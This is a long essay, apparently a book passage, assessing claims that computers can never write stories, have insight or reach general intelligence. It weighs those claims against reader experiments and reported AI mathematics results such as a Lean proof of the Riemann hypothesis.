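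He never thought the limit applied to machines in general. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain. His objections to language models have become more technical:

- Sensor data and video are too unpredictable for a model to guess every detail, as a language model does with words. A system should predict a simplified description of what comes next.
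- Language models lack a *world model*, which takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. Without one, he says, a system can't plan properly.
- Experts can't supply answers to every question people might ask, so the models look brilliant until someone strays outside what they trained on.

LeCun also says that a system which generates many candidate answers and uses a second network to choose among them is "no longer" a pure language model. This makes his claim much narrower, and it still doesn't account for R1-Zero, which solved most of its competition problems in single attempts, with no second network choosing. LeCun has since left Meta and chairs AMI Labs, a company that is building the kind of system he recommends. If it succeeds, that will show that his method works, but not that language models couldn't have succeeded too.

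## Arguments that machines cannot tell stories

Critics of text-only training accepted that a machine with senses or a better design might do what a language model couldn't. Angus Fletcher, professor of story science at Ohio State University, ruled out every computer, whatever it learned from. He published what he called a logical proof in the journal *Narrative* in January 2021 and a popular version, *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels*, in *Nautilus* the next month. There he wrote that computers cannot read or write literature, that "they never, never will," and that they could not manage even "the clumsiest fairytale."

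Fletcher's claim is about as testable as a prediction that something will never happen can be, because he named the things that computers would never write and did not hedge about methods or dates.

### Fletcher's proof

1. Stories run on cause and effect. A plot is a chain of events in which one leads to the next, and a character's motives are causes too. Fletcher traces even style and voice back to a narrator who thinks in this way.
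2. A computer does its thinking in the arithmetic logic unit, the part of the processor that handles sums and comparisons. The unit's circuits, called logic gates, perform only three basic operations, AND, OR and NOT.
3. Logic of this kind consists of equations, and an equation means the same in both directions. If 2 + 2 = 4, then 4 = 2 + 2. Causes run one way only.
4. So a computer can't think "A causes Z". The closest it gets is "if A then Z", which Fletcher counts as mere correlation.
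5. So no computer will ever write a short story, however many pages of Annie Proulx or O. Henry people feed it.

Fletcher says the argument does not apply to brains because neurons pass signals in one direction, so when neuron A connects to neuron Z, the brain is thinking that A causes Z.

Fletcher illustrates step 4 with a shopper called Bob, who buys toothpaste and a toothbrush because he wants clean teeth. Fletcher says a computer cannot distinguish this explanation from one in which buying the toothpaste caused Bob to buy the toothbrush.

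### Where the proof breaks

Step 3 isn't even true of the gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three different pairs of inputs give 0, so the inputs can't always be worked out from the output, and the gate runs one way just as a neuron does. In any case, a process can run one way without reasoning about causes, just as night always follows day without being caused by it.

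The bigger mistake is to treat a property of the circuits as a limit on the programs they run. A gate switches ones and zeros, and what these stand for depends on the program. No gate represents a cold front, but weather forecasting programs represent cold fronts perfectly well. Bob's shopping trip takes four lines of the programming language Python:

```
def shopping(wants_clean_teeth, paste_in_stock):
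    toothpaste = wants_clean_teeth and paste_in_stock
    toothbrush = wants_clean_teeth
    return toothpaste, toothbrush
```

Suppose Bob comes home with both items. Would he still have bought the toothbrush if the shop had run out of toothpaste?

1. Work back from what happened. The program returns two yeses only if Bob wants clean teeth, so he does.
2. Change one thing. Set `paste_in_stock` to false and leave Bob's wishes alone.
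3. Run the program again. Bob gets no toothpaste, but he still buys the toothbrush.

In the shop's past sales, everyone who bought one item also bought the other, so a program given only those sales would have wrongly predicted no toothbrush. The four-line version can distinguish the two explanations, and its only logical operation is an AND.

Fletcher could correctly object that a person had to tell the program what causes what. This is the serious version of his argument, which he took from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) complained that "today's machine-learning programs" can't tell whether the rooster's crowing makes the sun rise or the other way around. But they were criticizing how programs learned from data at the time, and Pearl has spent decades working out rules, his causal calculus, by which a machine *could* reason about causes. Fletcher calls the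 calculus brilliant but says no computer can ever run it, because human brains have to perform some of its core functions. He is partly right, because people usually supply the diagram of what causes what. Once they have, though, ordinary software can apply the rules, and researchers have released such software free for years.

Pearl has since weakened the point about data too, telling Mackenzie (2023) that ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof that observations alone can't answer causal questions. He hadn't allowed for training text that itself contains causal information, from which a model can learn, for example, that sunrise makes roosters crow.

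### Fletcher's answers, and Chun and Elkins

Fletcher answered several objections in the essay. He treated brains as machines and denied that he was making them magical. His argument doesn't rely on free will, emotion or consciousness.

Another of Fletcher's answers damages his own case. To the objection that computers are physical, so cause and effect operates inside them, he replied that the machinery is causal but the logic running on it is timeless. That distinction is fair, but he drops it when he turns to brains, and concludes from the one-way machinery of neurons that human thinking is causal. If a computer's wiring doesn't determine what it can think about, a brain's wiring doesn't either.

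He also agreed that a different kind of AI might tell stories if it used what he called "post-computer" technology, free of the limits of electronics. So his claim covers all computers but not all machines. Today's AI systems run on the gates he described, so they can still be counterexamples to his claim.

Jon Chun and Katherine Elkins of Kenyon College published a rebuttal in *Narrative* in January 2022, arguing that AI's literary abilities were "not too far off". They had been fine-tuning GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the works of single authors, and had presented results at a conference in 2020, before Fletcher's essay came out. Elkins (2026) recalls in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* that the models picked up recognizable voices, even unusual ones such as Faulkner's and Borges's, and could keep a theatre scene going for a page or two.

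Fletcher's reply in the same issue, "Why Computer AI Will Never Do What We Imagine It Can", was more than twice as long as the rebuttal. William Benzon, who had been writing about computers and literature since the 1970s, was impatient with both sides in *Can computers do narrative?* (2022). He thought it pointless to argue over where the limit lies while nobody understands how narrative works in either neurons or programs.

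Fletcher hasn't changed his position. In 2023 he appeared on Singularity's podcast *The Feedback Loop*, whose host summed up his view of ChatGPT as a "human-guided prank". In Ohio State Alumni Magazine's *Ohio State’s Angus Fletcher*, he speaks of AI's "permanent incompetence" and says that world models or quantum computers wouldn't cure it, because logic gates have a hardware limit. He adds that AI can't make plans, since "Plans are plots are stories." This second prediction from the same premises has failed, because AI agents routinely plan and carry out a day's worth of programming. Fletcher may mean only that AI doesn't start projects nobody asked for, but writers can work on commission, so that limit wouldn't stop a computer from writing a story.

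### What readers think of AI stories

Readers can judge whether a text is a story, and a decent one, without knowing who wrote it. The early results were mixed. Appel, Malecki and colleagues collected 200 stories, half from ChatGPT and half from students, and gave them to 380 readers. The readers found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining, but the ChatGPT stories drew them in less, apparently because they used fewer personal pronouns. In 2024 Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu compared human and ChatGPT versions of the same stories and similarly found ChatGPT's nearly as good but less engaging, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*.

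Later tests favored AI stories. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, some by AI and some by award-winning authors, and 964 people voted. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, they rated the AI stories higher on average and couldn't reliably tell which were which. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) compared two ChatGPT stories with one by the Italian novelist Alberto Moravia. The AI stories were rated slightly higher, but with only 20 readers this is very weak evidence.

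Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University ran the largest of these comparisons, published in 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* describes the design. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six stories, three by humans and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told every reader who had written the story, sometimes falsely, so that they could separate the effect of the text from the effect of the stated author.

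Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher than the human ones for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with* (2026). They rated an AI story another 3% higher when they believed a person had written it. In two further experiments, 905 people read a pair of stories on the same theme and tried to pick the human one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one experiment they were right 52% of the time, but in the other only 39%, which means that they tended to take ChatGPT's story for the human one. People who read a lot of fiction did no better than others, but people who had used AI a lot did.

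The experiment's weakness is that it used only three stories on each side. ChatGPT's stories beat those three human stories, but three different human stories might have won.

### Expert readers

Ordinary readers may like easy prose, so it matters what trained writers think. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree in creative writing, for passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. 28 of the MFA writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which.

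In a second round, the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time, and repeated the comparison. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

| Question | Readers | Prompted model | Model trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | MFA-trained | 27% | 58% |
| Which is better written? | General | 57% | 70% |
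| Which is closer to the author's style? | MFA-trained | 29% | 74% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | General | 51% | 80% |

(The paper states the last column directly. The other percentages follow from its odds ratios, which equal (*p*/(1 − *p*))², where *p* is the chance that a reader picks the AI passage. An odds ratio of 0.13 gives 27%.)

Experts could see flaws in the prompted models' writing that most readers couldn't, and a little extra training removed them. The training mostly got rid of the clichés, and the share of AI passages that a leading detector caught fell from 97% to 3%. Training the model and generating the text cost $81 for the median author.

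This is strong evidence against Fletcher's claim that computers have no literary style or poetic voice. It is weaker evidence about plot, because the instructions described in detail what each passage should contain, so readers were judging 450 words of prose rather than the model's ability to invent events.

### Formulaic plots

In 2026, researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind studied plot on a much larger scale. They gave five language models about 10,000 writing prompts, each already paired with a human-written story, and collected more than 50,000 AI stories of around 5,000 words each. They compared narrative choices, such as how far a story jumps about in time, and ignored style. Using these choices alone, a classifier separated human from AI stories with a macro-F1 score of about 93%. The AI stories over-explained their themes and kept to one tidy line of events,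 while the human stories moved around more in time and had heroes who made more morally doubtful choices.

Elkins reports that Jill Walker Rettberg and Hermann Wigers had already found something similar in 11,800 AI stories. In the typical story, the hero lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organizing a community event.

These faults are real, but Fletcher predicted different ones. He said that the best computers could do was "spit out word soups" without coherent plots. The models' plots are so coherent that they are dull, with each event leading neatly to the next.

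Elkins has a better account of what is missing. She argues that in good fiction, an event has to surprise readers when it happens and seem inevitable afterwards. Darcy's letter in *Pride and Prejudice* shocks Elizabeth, but Jane Austen has already planted clues about Wickham's evasiveness. A language model writes forwards, one fragment at a time, so it may have to write the clue before it has selected the surprise. Elkins writes that current systems cannot work backwards from an intended effect.

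That claim seems too strong for models that reason before answering, since they can decide on the ending first and then write towards it, though this may not be enough to hold a whole novel together. Elkins also blames the training that makes chatbots helpful and inoffensive, since it probably discourages conflict, and she notes that researchers tend to use default settings and bland prompts. She finds it hard to imagine that the limitations are permanent.

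### Grading the prediction

| What no computer would ever write | Grade | First demonstration | Time to first demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clumsiest fairy tale | Failed | GPT-2 and GPT-3, by 2020 | None |
| A short story | Failed | ChatGPT, November 2022, at the latest | 1 year 9 months |
| A good novel | Standing | – | – |
| An Emmy-winning television series | Untested | – | – |

The fairy tale is such a low standard that early GPT models had met it before Fletcher published. If "nearly as good" is good enough, models could routinely write short stories by September 2024, when Chu and Liu published, a little over three and a half years after Fletcher did. Fletcher can't object that the models learned storytelling from human stories, because he had said that no amount of Proulx or O. Henry would help.

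The verdict on novels is less certain. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't yet maintain coherence, quality and plot over thousands of words without human help, though they thought that ability was "merely a matter of time". Elkins still called long fiction difficult in 2026. Both were describing models that are now old, and nobody seems to have blind-tested whole novels by the newest ones, so the grade of "standing" is provisional. The grade applies only to *good* novels. Fletcher also wrote that computers will never write "the world's worst novels", but an agent that writes an outline and then thirty chapters can surely produce a bad novel.

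No computer is known to have written a series that competed for an Emmy. If one did, voters would probably know, and that would count against the series.

The prediction has partly failed. The proof is weaker still, because it applies equally to every item on the list. If logic gates can't handle cause and effect, they can't produce a fairy tale any more than a novel. If computers never write a good novel, it will have to be for some other reason.

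### Kelly: an artist needs a community

In a 2019 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, the Harvard philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly argued that an AI can never be an artist, because being one depends on a person's place in a society. No story, however good, could refute this argument. In Kelly's account, Arnold Schoenberg counts as a great innovator because listeners eventually heard in his strange new music a vision of how things ought to be that answered the needs of his time. A monkey that typed out *Othello* by luck would not be a playwright.

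Kelly said artists needn't be aware of what their culture needs, so long as the rest of us can properly see their work as a response to it. He thought it would be a mistake to see a machine's work that way. He wasn't saying, as other critics have, that creativity comes from consciousness. In the form of a ceiling argument, the required property is social standing and the task is *being an artist*. That task isn't a level of performance, so an AI could write every book on the bestseller list without contradicting him.

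Evidence can address part of this, whether people actually withhold that standing, and so far they seem to. Justin Berg of the University of Michigan and his co-authors ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, which Dolan (2026) describes in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. Telling readers that AI had written a text lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and calling the work a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the drop.

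But what people say about a story can differ from what they do. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson gave 654 people part of a short story, told some of them that AI had written it, and measured how much money and work they would give to read the rest. The AI label lowered their opinion of the story but not the price they would pay, the work they would do or the time they spent reading. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

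None of these experiments comes very close to what Kelly meant, because Schoenberg's standing took decades to establish and didn't come from strangers rating a single piece. A better test would be whether readers who know a book is by an AI argue about it for years, and whether it changes how other writers work. Even then, Kelly could say those readers were mistaken, since he had warned that people who accept machine creativity in place of their own will have forgotten what creativity is for. So his claim is untested, and the part about what people *ought* to count as art will remain untested.

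## Arguments from consciousness

Kelly kept consciousness out of his argument, but several critics in the same period made it central to theirs. They often conflated the claim that no computer will ever be conscious with the claim that computers will never do certain things because they lack consciousness. Consciousness here means having experiences, such as the taste of a lemon or the pain of a burn. Only the second claim limits what computers can do, since someone can be sure that a chess program feels nothing and still expect it to win.

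The argument that AI can never do a task because it lacks consciousness depends on the premise that the task requires consciousness. Critics rarely defended this premise at length and mostly relied on two older arguments, one by Searle and one by the physicist Roger Penrose.

### Searle and Penrose

In the Chinese room thought experiment, Searle imagines answering questions about stories in Chinese, which he doesn't understand, by following a rule book. He also answers questions about stories in English, a detail that retellings often leave out. To the people outside, his answers in both languages are equally good, but he understands only the English ones. He attributed the difference to programs handling symbols only by their shape, whereas a mind has thoughts *about* things. The usual objection is that Searle is only a component, and that the whole system of man, rule book and paper understands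 Chinese. He replied that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand a word of Chinese.

Searle set no limit on computers' performance, but Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that mathematicians can see truths no computation could establish. He concluded that conscious thinking has an ingredient no computer can reproduce. His argument is about computations that never stop, such as a search for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers. Mathematicians can often prove that a particular computation will never stop. Suppose a single program, A, contains all their methods for doing so.

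1. Number every computation that takes one whole number as input, so that C₅(8) means computation 5 run on the number 8.
2. Give A two numbers, *p* and *n*. It stops only if it has established that Cₚ(*n*) runs for ever.
3. Give A the same number twice. A(*n*, *n*) depends on one number only, so it must be on the list too. Call its position *k*, so that A(*n*, *n*) is Cₖ(*n*).
4. Now use *k* as the input. A(*k*, *k*) is the same computation as Cₖ(*k*), which is the one A is examining.
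5. If A(*k*, *k*) stops, A has established that Cₖ(*k*) runs for ever. But they are the same computation, which can't both stop and run for ever. So if A makes no mistakes, Cₖ(*k*) runs for ever and A can never report it.
6. We have just worked out that Cₖ(*k*) runs for ever. We therefore know something that A can't establish, so A didn't contain all our methods.

The standard objection is to step 6. Step 5 proves only that Cₖ(*k*) runs for ever *if A makes no mistakes*. To drop the "if", we would have to know that the whole body of human mathematical methods is free of error, and nobody knows that. A program can prove the version with the "if" as easily as we can. Penrose's formal conclusion is only that mathematicians don't find truths by following an algorithm that they can know to be sound. They might still follow one that sometimes goes wrong, or one too complicated for anybody to vouch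 for, though Penrose had further arguments against both.

Even if Penrose was right, the limit he found is a strange one. His argument would show only that A can't prove its own soundness, and nothing in the six steps rules out a program that proves theorems people find very hard.

### Bishop's three claims

J. Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths, University of London, used both arguments in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020; journal version January 2021). He maintained that no possible computational system can produce understanding, mathematical insight or raw sensation. He acknowledged that people had disputed both arguments for decades, but noted the philosopher John Burgess's remark that logicians don't agree on exactly where Penrose goes wrong.

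Bishop's own argument, which he calls Dancing with Pixies, is about sensation. It starts with a machine that moves from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 as a clock ticks, but stays put while somebody holds a brake on. If the brake is on for the first tick only, the machine goes through states 1, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2. Over the same period a mileage counter shows 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Anyone can write a key in which 0, 1 and 4 stand for state 1, 2 and 5 stand for state 2, and 3 stands for state 3. By that key, the counter has gone through the same states as the machine. The same method works for any program whose inputs we know, and a rock can replace the counter because it also changes from moment to moment. So if going through the right states made a robot conscious, the rock would be conscious too. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that running a program is never enough for consciousness.

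The philosopher David Chalmers objected that the counter matches only the run that happened. If somebody had pressed the brake later, the machine would have waited and the counter would have rolled on. Bishop replied that moves a machine never made can't affect what it felt during the moves it did make. Chalmers seems to be right, since calling a system a computer is mostly a claim about what it would do with other inputs. But even if Bishop is right, he has shown only that programs don't feel, which isn't enough to support the limits on performance that he went on to predict.

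### Marks and Koch

Robert J. Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, argues in *Non-Computable You: What You Do That Artificial Intelligence Never Will* (2022) that no algorithm can produce sentience, understanding or creativity, among other things. He doesn't derive the others from sentience, so his is only partly an argument from consciousness. He relies on Searle for understanding and on the Lovelace test for creativity. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed that test in 2001, and a program passes it by producing something its designers can't explain.

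The test, which a machine passes if its output can't be explained, made more sense when programmers wrote the rules it followed. Nobody can trace how a network with billions of weights arrived at a particular sentence, so every chatbot passes if an explanation requires that. If a general account of how training works is enough, no chatbot will ever pass, however good its ideas are.

*The Feeling of Life Itself* (2019), by Christof Koch, then chief scientist of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, argues that digital computers can't be conscious but sets no limit on their intelligence. Koch defends integrated information theory, devised by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, which equates consciousness with a quantity called Φ. Φ is roughly how much more a system's parts affect each other as a whole than they would if the system were cut into pieces. Each transistor in an ordinary chip affects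 only a few others, so the chip's Φ is tiny whatever program it runs. Koch concludes that even a perfect simulation of a human brain would feel nothing, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make the computer wet. He still expected machines to become highly intelligent, because he regards intelligence as a matter of doing and consciousness as a matter of being.

Tononi's theory has serious critics. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that it implies some large, regular arrangements of simple logic gates are more conscious than a person, even though they do almost nothing useful. Tononi accepted this implication.

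| Author | What computers lack | What they will therefore never do |
|---|---|---|
| Searle, 1980 | Understanding | Nothing |
| Penrose, 1989 and 1994 | A non-computable ingredient of conscious thought | See certain mathematical truths that people can see |
| Koch, 2019 | Integrated information | Nothing |
| Bishop, 2021 | Understanding, mathematical insight, sensation | Solve problems as generally as people do; carry knowledge easily from one domain to another; act on goals of their own; become safe from public disgrace like Tay's |
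| Marks, 2022 | Sentience, understanding, creativity | Create anything; understand anything |

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and within a day users had it posting racist messages. Bishop wrote that chatbots without understanding "will ever remain prey" to such behaviour. The prediction still stands. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the same social network. Developers try to prevent such episodes, but none can promise that there won't be another.

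His evidence for an unbridgeable "humanity gap" in general problem solving has held up less well. He quoted someone close to the driverless-car company Waymo, who said in 2018 that the unusual situations on the road are endless. By the spring of 2025, Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week, although the unusual situations probably are endless and remote staff still sometimes advise the cars.

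### Research mathematics

Mathematical insight is a better test than driving or conversation, because people can check whether a proof is valid without judging whether the machine merely sounded clever.

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems, all of which already had known answers. That October, according to the Lean project's timeline, an AI-written proof settled problem 707 on the list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Two mathematicians had supplied the counterexample, and ChatGPT wrote only the formal proof that it works.

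Over the next year AI took over much more of the work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's 80-year-old guess about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) describes it as the first somewhat famous problem resolved by a language model. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. In October it released 706 significant results at once.

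Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the zeta function, which for *s* greater than 1 is

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, those of the form *a* + *bi*. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that at all its other zeros *a* is exactly ½, which would keep the prime numbers about as evenly spread as they can be.

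Alpöge published no paper in ordinary language, only 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Written out, it would run to some 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. No person has read it through, so confidence in it rests on four checks, which the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the next day:

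1. *The statement is the right one.* Lean checks that a proof is valid, but people have to make sure that it proves what they meant. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, before anyone had a proof. Nobody could have bent the statement to fit.
2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same proof file. There were 175,187 modules, by the count of Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.
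3. *The code proves that statement.* Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.
4. *Every step is valid.* Several checking programs, which different people had written in different languages, accepted the exported proof. One of them took little more than three minutes on 64 processor threads, and it comes with its own proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false one.

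### What people contributed

In his announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge divides the credit between himself and Claude. He chose the direction, which was to combine two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting, and he found the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

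He gives one example. Mathematicians had long ago proved a relative of the hypothesis, about counting points on curves over finite number systems. Sergei Stepanov's method builds a polynomial that is zero *m* times over at each of the *N* points. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so *mN* ≤ *D*, and a larger *m* gives a tighter limit on *N*. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero several times over. The new proof imitates these repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that the chain should have √*X* links for a sum over numbers up to *X*. Alpöge expected that line to make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and he counted tens of such moments.

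People contributed in other ways too. Many mathematicians built Mathlib over several years. On Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge were pursuing a rival solution based on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A heated dispute followed about how much of the achievement belonged to AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. It is more than 900 pages long, and mathematicians are still checking it.

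Alpöge pointed Claude at the right analogy, and a critic could say that this was the decisive insight. His suggestion matters, but a supervisor who suggests a promising analogy hasn't proved the theorem, and by Alpöge's own account the ideas that amazed him came afterwards.

If insight means the ability to find the ideas that a hard proof needs, Bishop's claim that computation can't produce it has failed. The unit distance result first showed this, five years and four months after his paper appeared. His prediction about carrying knowledge between domains has at least partly failed, because the Riemann proof adapts an argument about finite number systems to the integers. The humanity gap in *general* problem solving is harder to judge because, as Williams points out, models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

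Claude's proof does not refute Penrose's argument, because the proof stays inside one formal system with fixed axioms, and Penrose's six steps never ruled out such a proof. The popular version of the argument, that Gödel's theorem keeps machines from doing creative mathematics, has been refuted.

### Proof without insight

Bishop could answer that insight is an experience, the moment when a mathematician sees why something must be true, and that Claude had no such moment. Nobody can show that it did. This reply preserves the claim that computers lack insight only by accepting that the Riemann hypothesis can be proved without it. A critic who accepts this and still says computers will never have insight can't name a theorem that they will be unable to prove for lack of it.

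Before the proof, it was reasonable to think that insight was needed. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, said in March 2026 that people prize such problems partly because they are thought to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. He later guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come around 2050. If the hypothesis had still been open in 2050, critics could fairly have cited that as evidence for their view, so they have to accept the proof as evidence against it.

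Marks could answer differently. He has said that AlphaGo wasn't creative because it was built to play go and did so, and he could argue that Claude wasn't creative because it was asked for a proof and supplied one. But that rule would also exclude the Sistine Chapel ceiling, which a pope commissioned.

De Toffoli and Duede make the most thoughtful complaint about the proof, and it doesn't mention consciousness. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that mathematicians have valued proofs because people can follow them, share them and learn from them, which nobody can yet do with 17 million lines of code. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard made much the same point, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026): "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

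They are right about the present state of the proof, but "empty" seems too strong when one expert has already found ideas in it that astonished him. Some of the length is also due to Alpöge, who admitted that he let the proof grow as a joke and that most of it is probably unnecessary. If a person or a model turns it into a few hundred readable pages, this complaint will no longer apply, yet whether Claude is conscious will not have changed. Conscious people also write proofs that hardly anyone can follow, such as the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a twentieth-century theorem, which fills thousands of journal pages.

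### Whether AI systems are conscious

Nobody knows whether any present AI system is conscious, and AI systems' mathematical proofs don't settle the question. Most scientists think that mice feel pain, although mice can't prove theorems. The main theories of consciousness disagree for reasons that have little to do with ability. According to integrated information theory, Claude on ordinary chips feels almost nothing, however well it does mathematics. According to global workspace theory, consciousness depends on whether a system broadcasts information to many specialized parts at once, so suitable software could be conscious even if it were bad at mathematics.

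In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues checked the AI systems of the time for features that are important in several theories of consciousness. They judged that none of the systems was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the features. Their method assumes that the right computation is enough for consciousness, which Searle, Bishop and Koch deny. Asking the models whether they are conscious doesn't help much, because they learned to talk about feelings from text by people who have them, and would probably talk that way whether or not they felt anything.

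## Arguments from mathematics and logic

Penrose and Bishop derived limits on machines from what they believed about consciousness. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, thought that mathematics alone was enough. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) they argued that no computer will ever reach AGI, which they defined as coping with the world's problems about as well as people do. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

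1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the brain and the rest of the nervous system.
2. A computer can only run mathematical models.
3. Nobody can make a mathematical model of a complex system that is good enough to reproduce what the system does.
4. So no computer will ever have human intelligence.

The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) reports that Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith considered AGI impossible and compared it to a perpetual motion machine. They also said that nobody could engineer a machine to rival the cognitive performance of a crow.

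### Ships, gulls and gamblers

Duckham's *Why machines will never rule the world* (2023), a review of Landgrebe and Smith's book of the same title, illustrates complex systems by contrasting a gull with a cargo ship. An officer who knows the ship's position, speed and heading can work out where it will be tomorrow. Nobody can do that for a gull flying beside the ship, because the gull has to keep eating to stay in the air, reacts to wind, fish and other gulls, and changes its habits as it learns. A gust that delays it by a second may lead it to different fish and change what it does for the rest of the afternoon. Landgrebe and Smith call the ship a logic system and the gull a complex one.

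Landgrebe and Smith now put most weight on *non-ergodicity*, one of the seven properties they use to identify complex systems. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) gives the example of a bet that multiplies a gambler's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the bet looks good. But a gambler who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, gamblers who each started with $100 have about $13,150 on average, because a few are extremely rich, while the typical gambler has 52 cents.

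Landgrebe and Smith say, correctly, that real complex systems are far less regular than this bet. But non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a system impossible to model on a computer, since one line of arithmetic gives the typical gambler's outcome.

They connect the idea to machine learning through the quantity that training reduces, the average error on *n* examples:

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Here *f*(*xᵢ*) is the network's answer to example *xᵢ*, *yᵢ* is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. Theory guarantees a low error on new cases only if they come from the same source as the training examples. People and their surroundings keep changing, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the guarantee never applies to human intelligence. This is a fair warning about reliability, but a system without a guarantee may still do well, just as a person may after moving to a foreign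 country.

### The unstated premise

The four-step argument shows at most that a computer can't reproduce the brain, not that it can't do what the brain can do. To reach that conclusion, Landgrebe and Smith need the premise that a machine can match an ability only by modelling the organ that produces it. Their own summary of the book, in Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, builds most of this premise into the definition of AI as mathematical modelling, mainly of the brain's functions. The book's foreword states the premise outright, saying that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is "a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system".

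Chess is a counterexample, because Kasparov's play came from a complex system and Deep Blue beat him without any model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith would reply that chess is a closed world with complete rules, and they agree that machines can outperform people in such worlds.

Translation has no complete set of rules, and it depends on knowledge of everything people write about. Yet in an earlier paper with much the same argument, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith counted machine translation among the successes of machine learning. Human translators use the same unmodellable brain for translation as for everything else, so the brain's complexity can't be what determines whether a machine can translate.

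Proponents of permanent limits had a stronger case when they said that nobody can model a nervous system. *Your Book Review* (2023), published anonymously on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that researchers had mapped every connection between the 302 neurons of a tiny roundworm and still couldn't model its behaviour. By then, however, ChatGPT could already hold conversations, so its developers evidently hadn't needed to model a nervous system.

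### Impossible, or just very hard

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's own university, published the most thorough objection. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, separates two claims:

- Mathematicians currently have no method for modelling complex systems fully.
- They could never have one.

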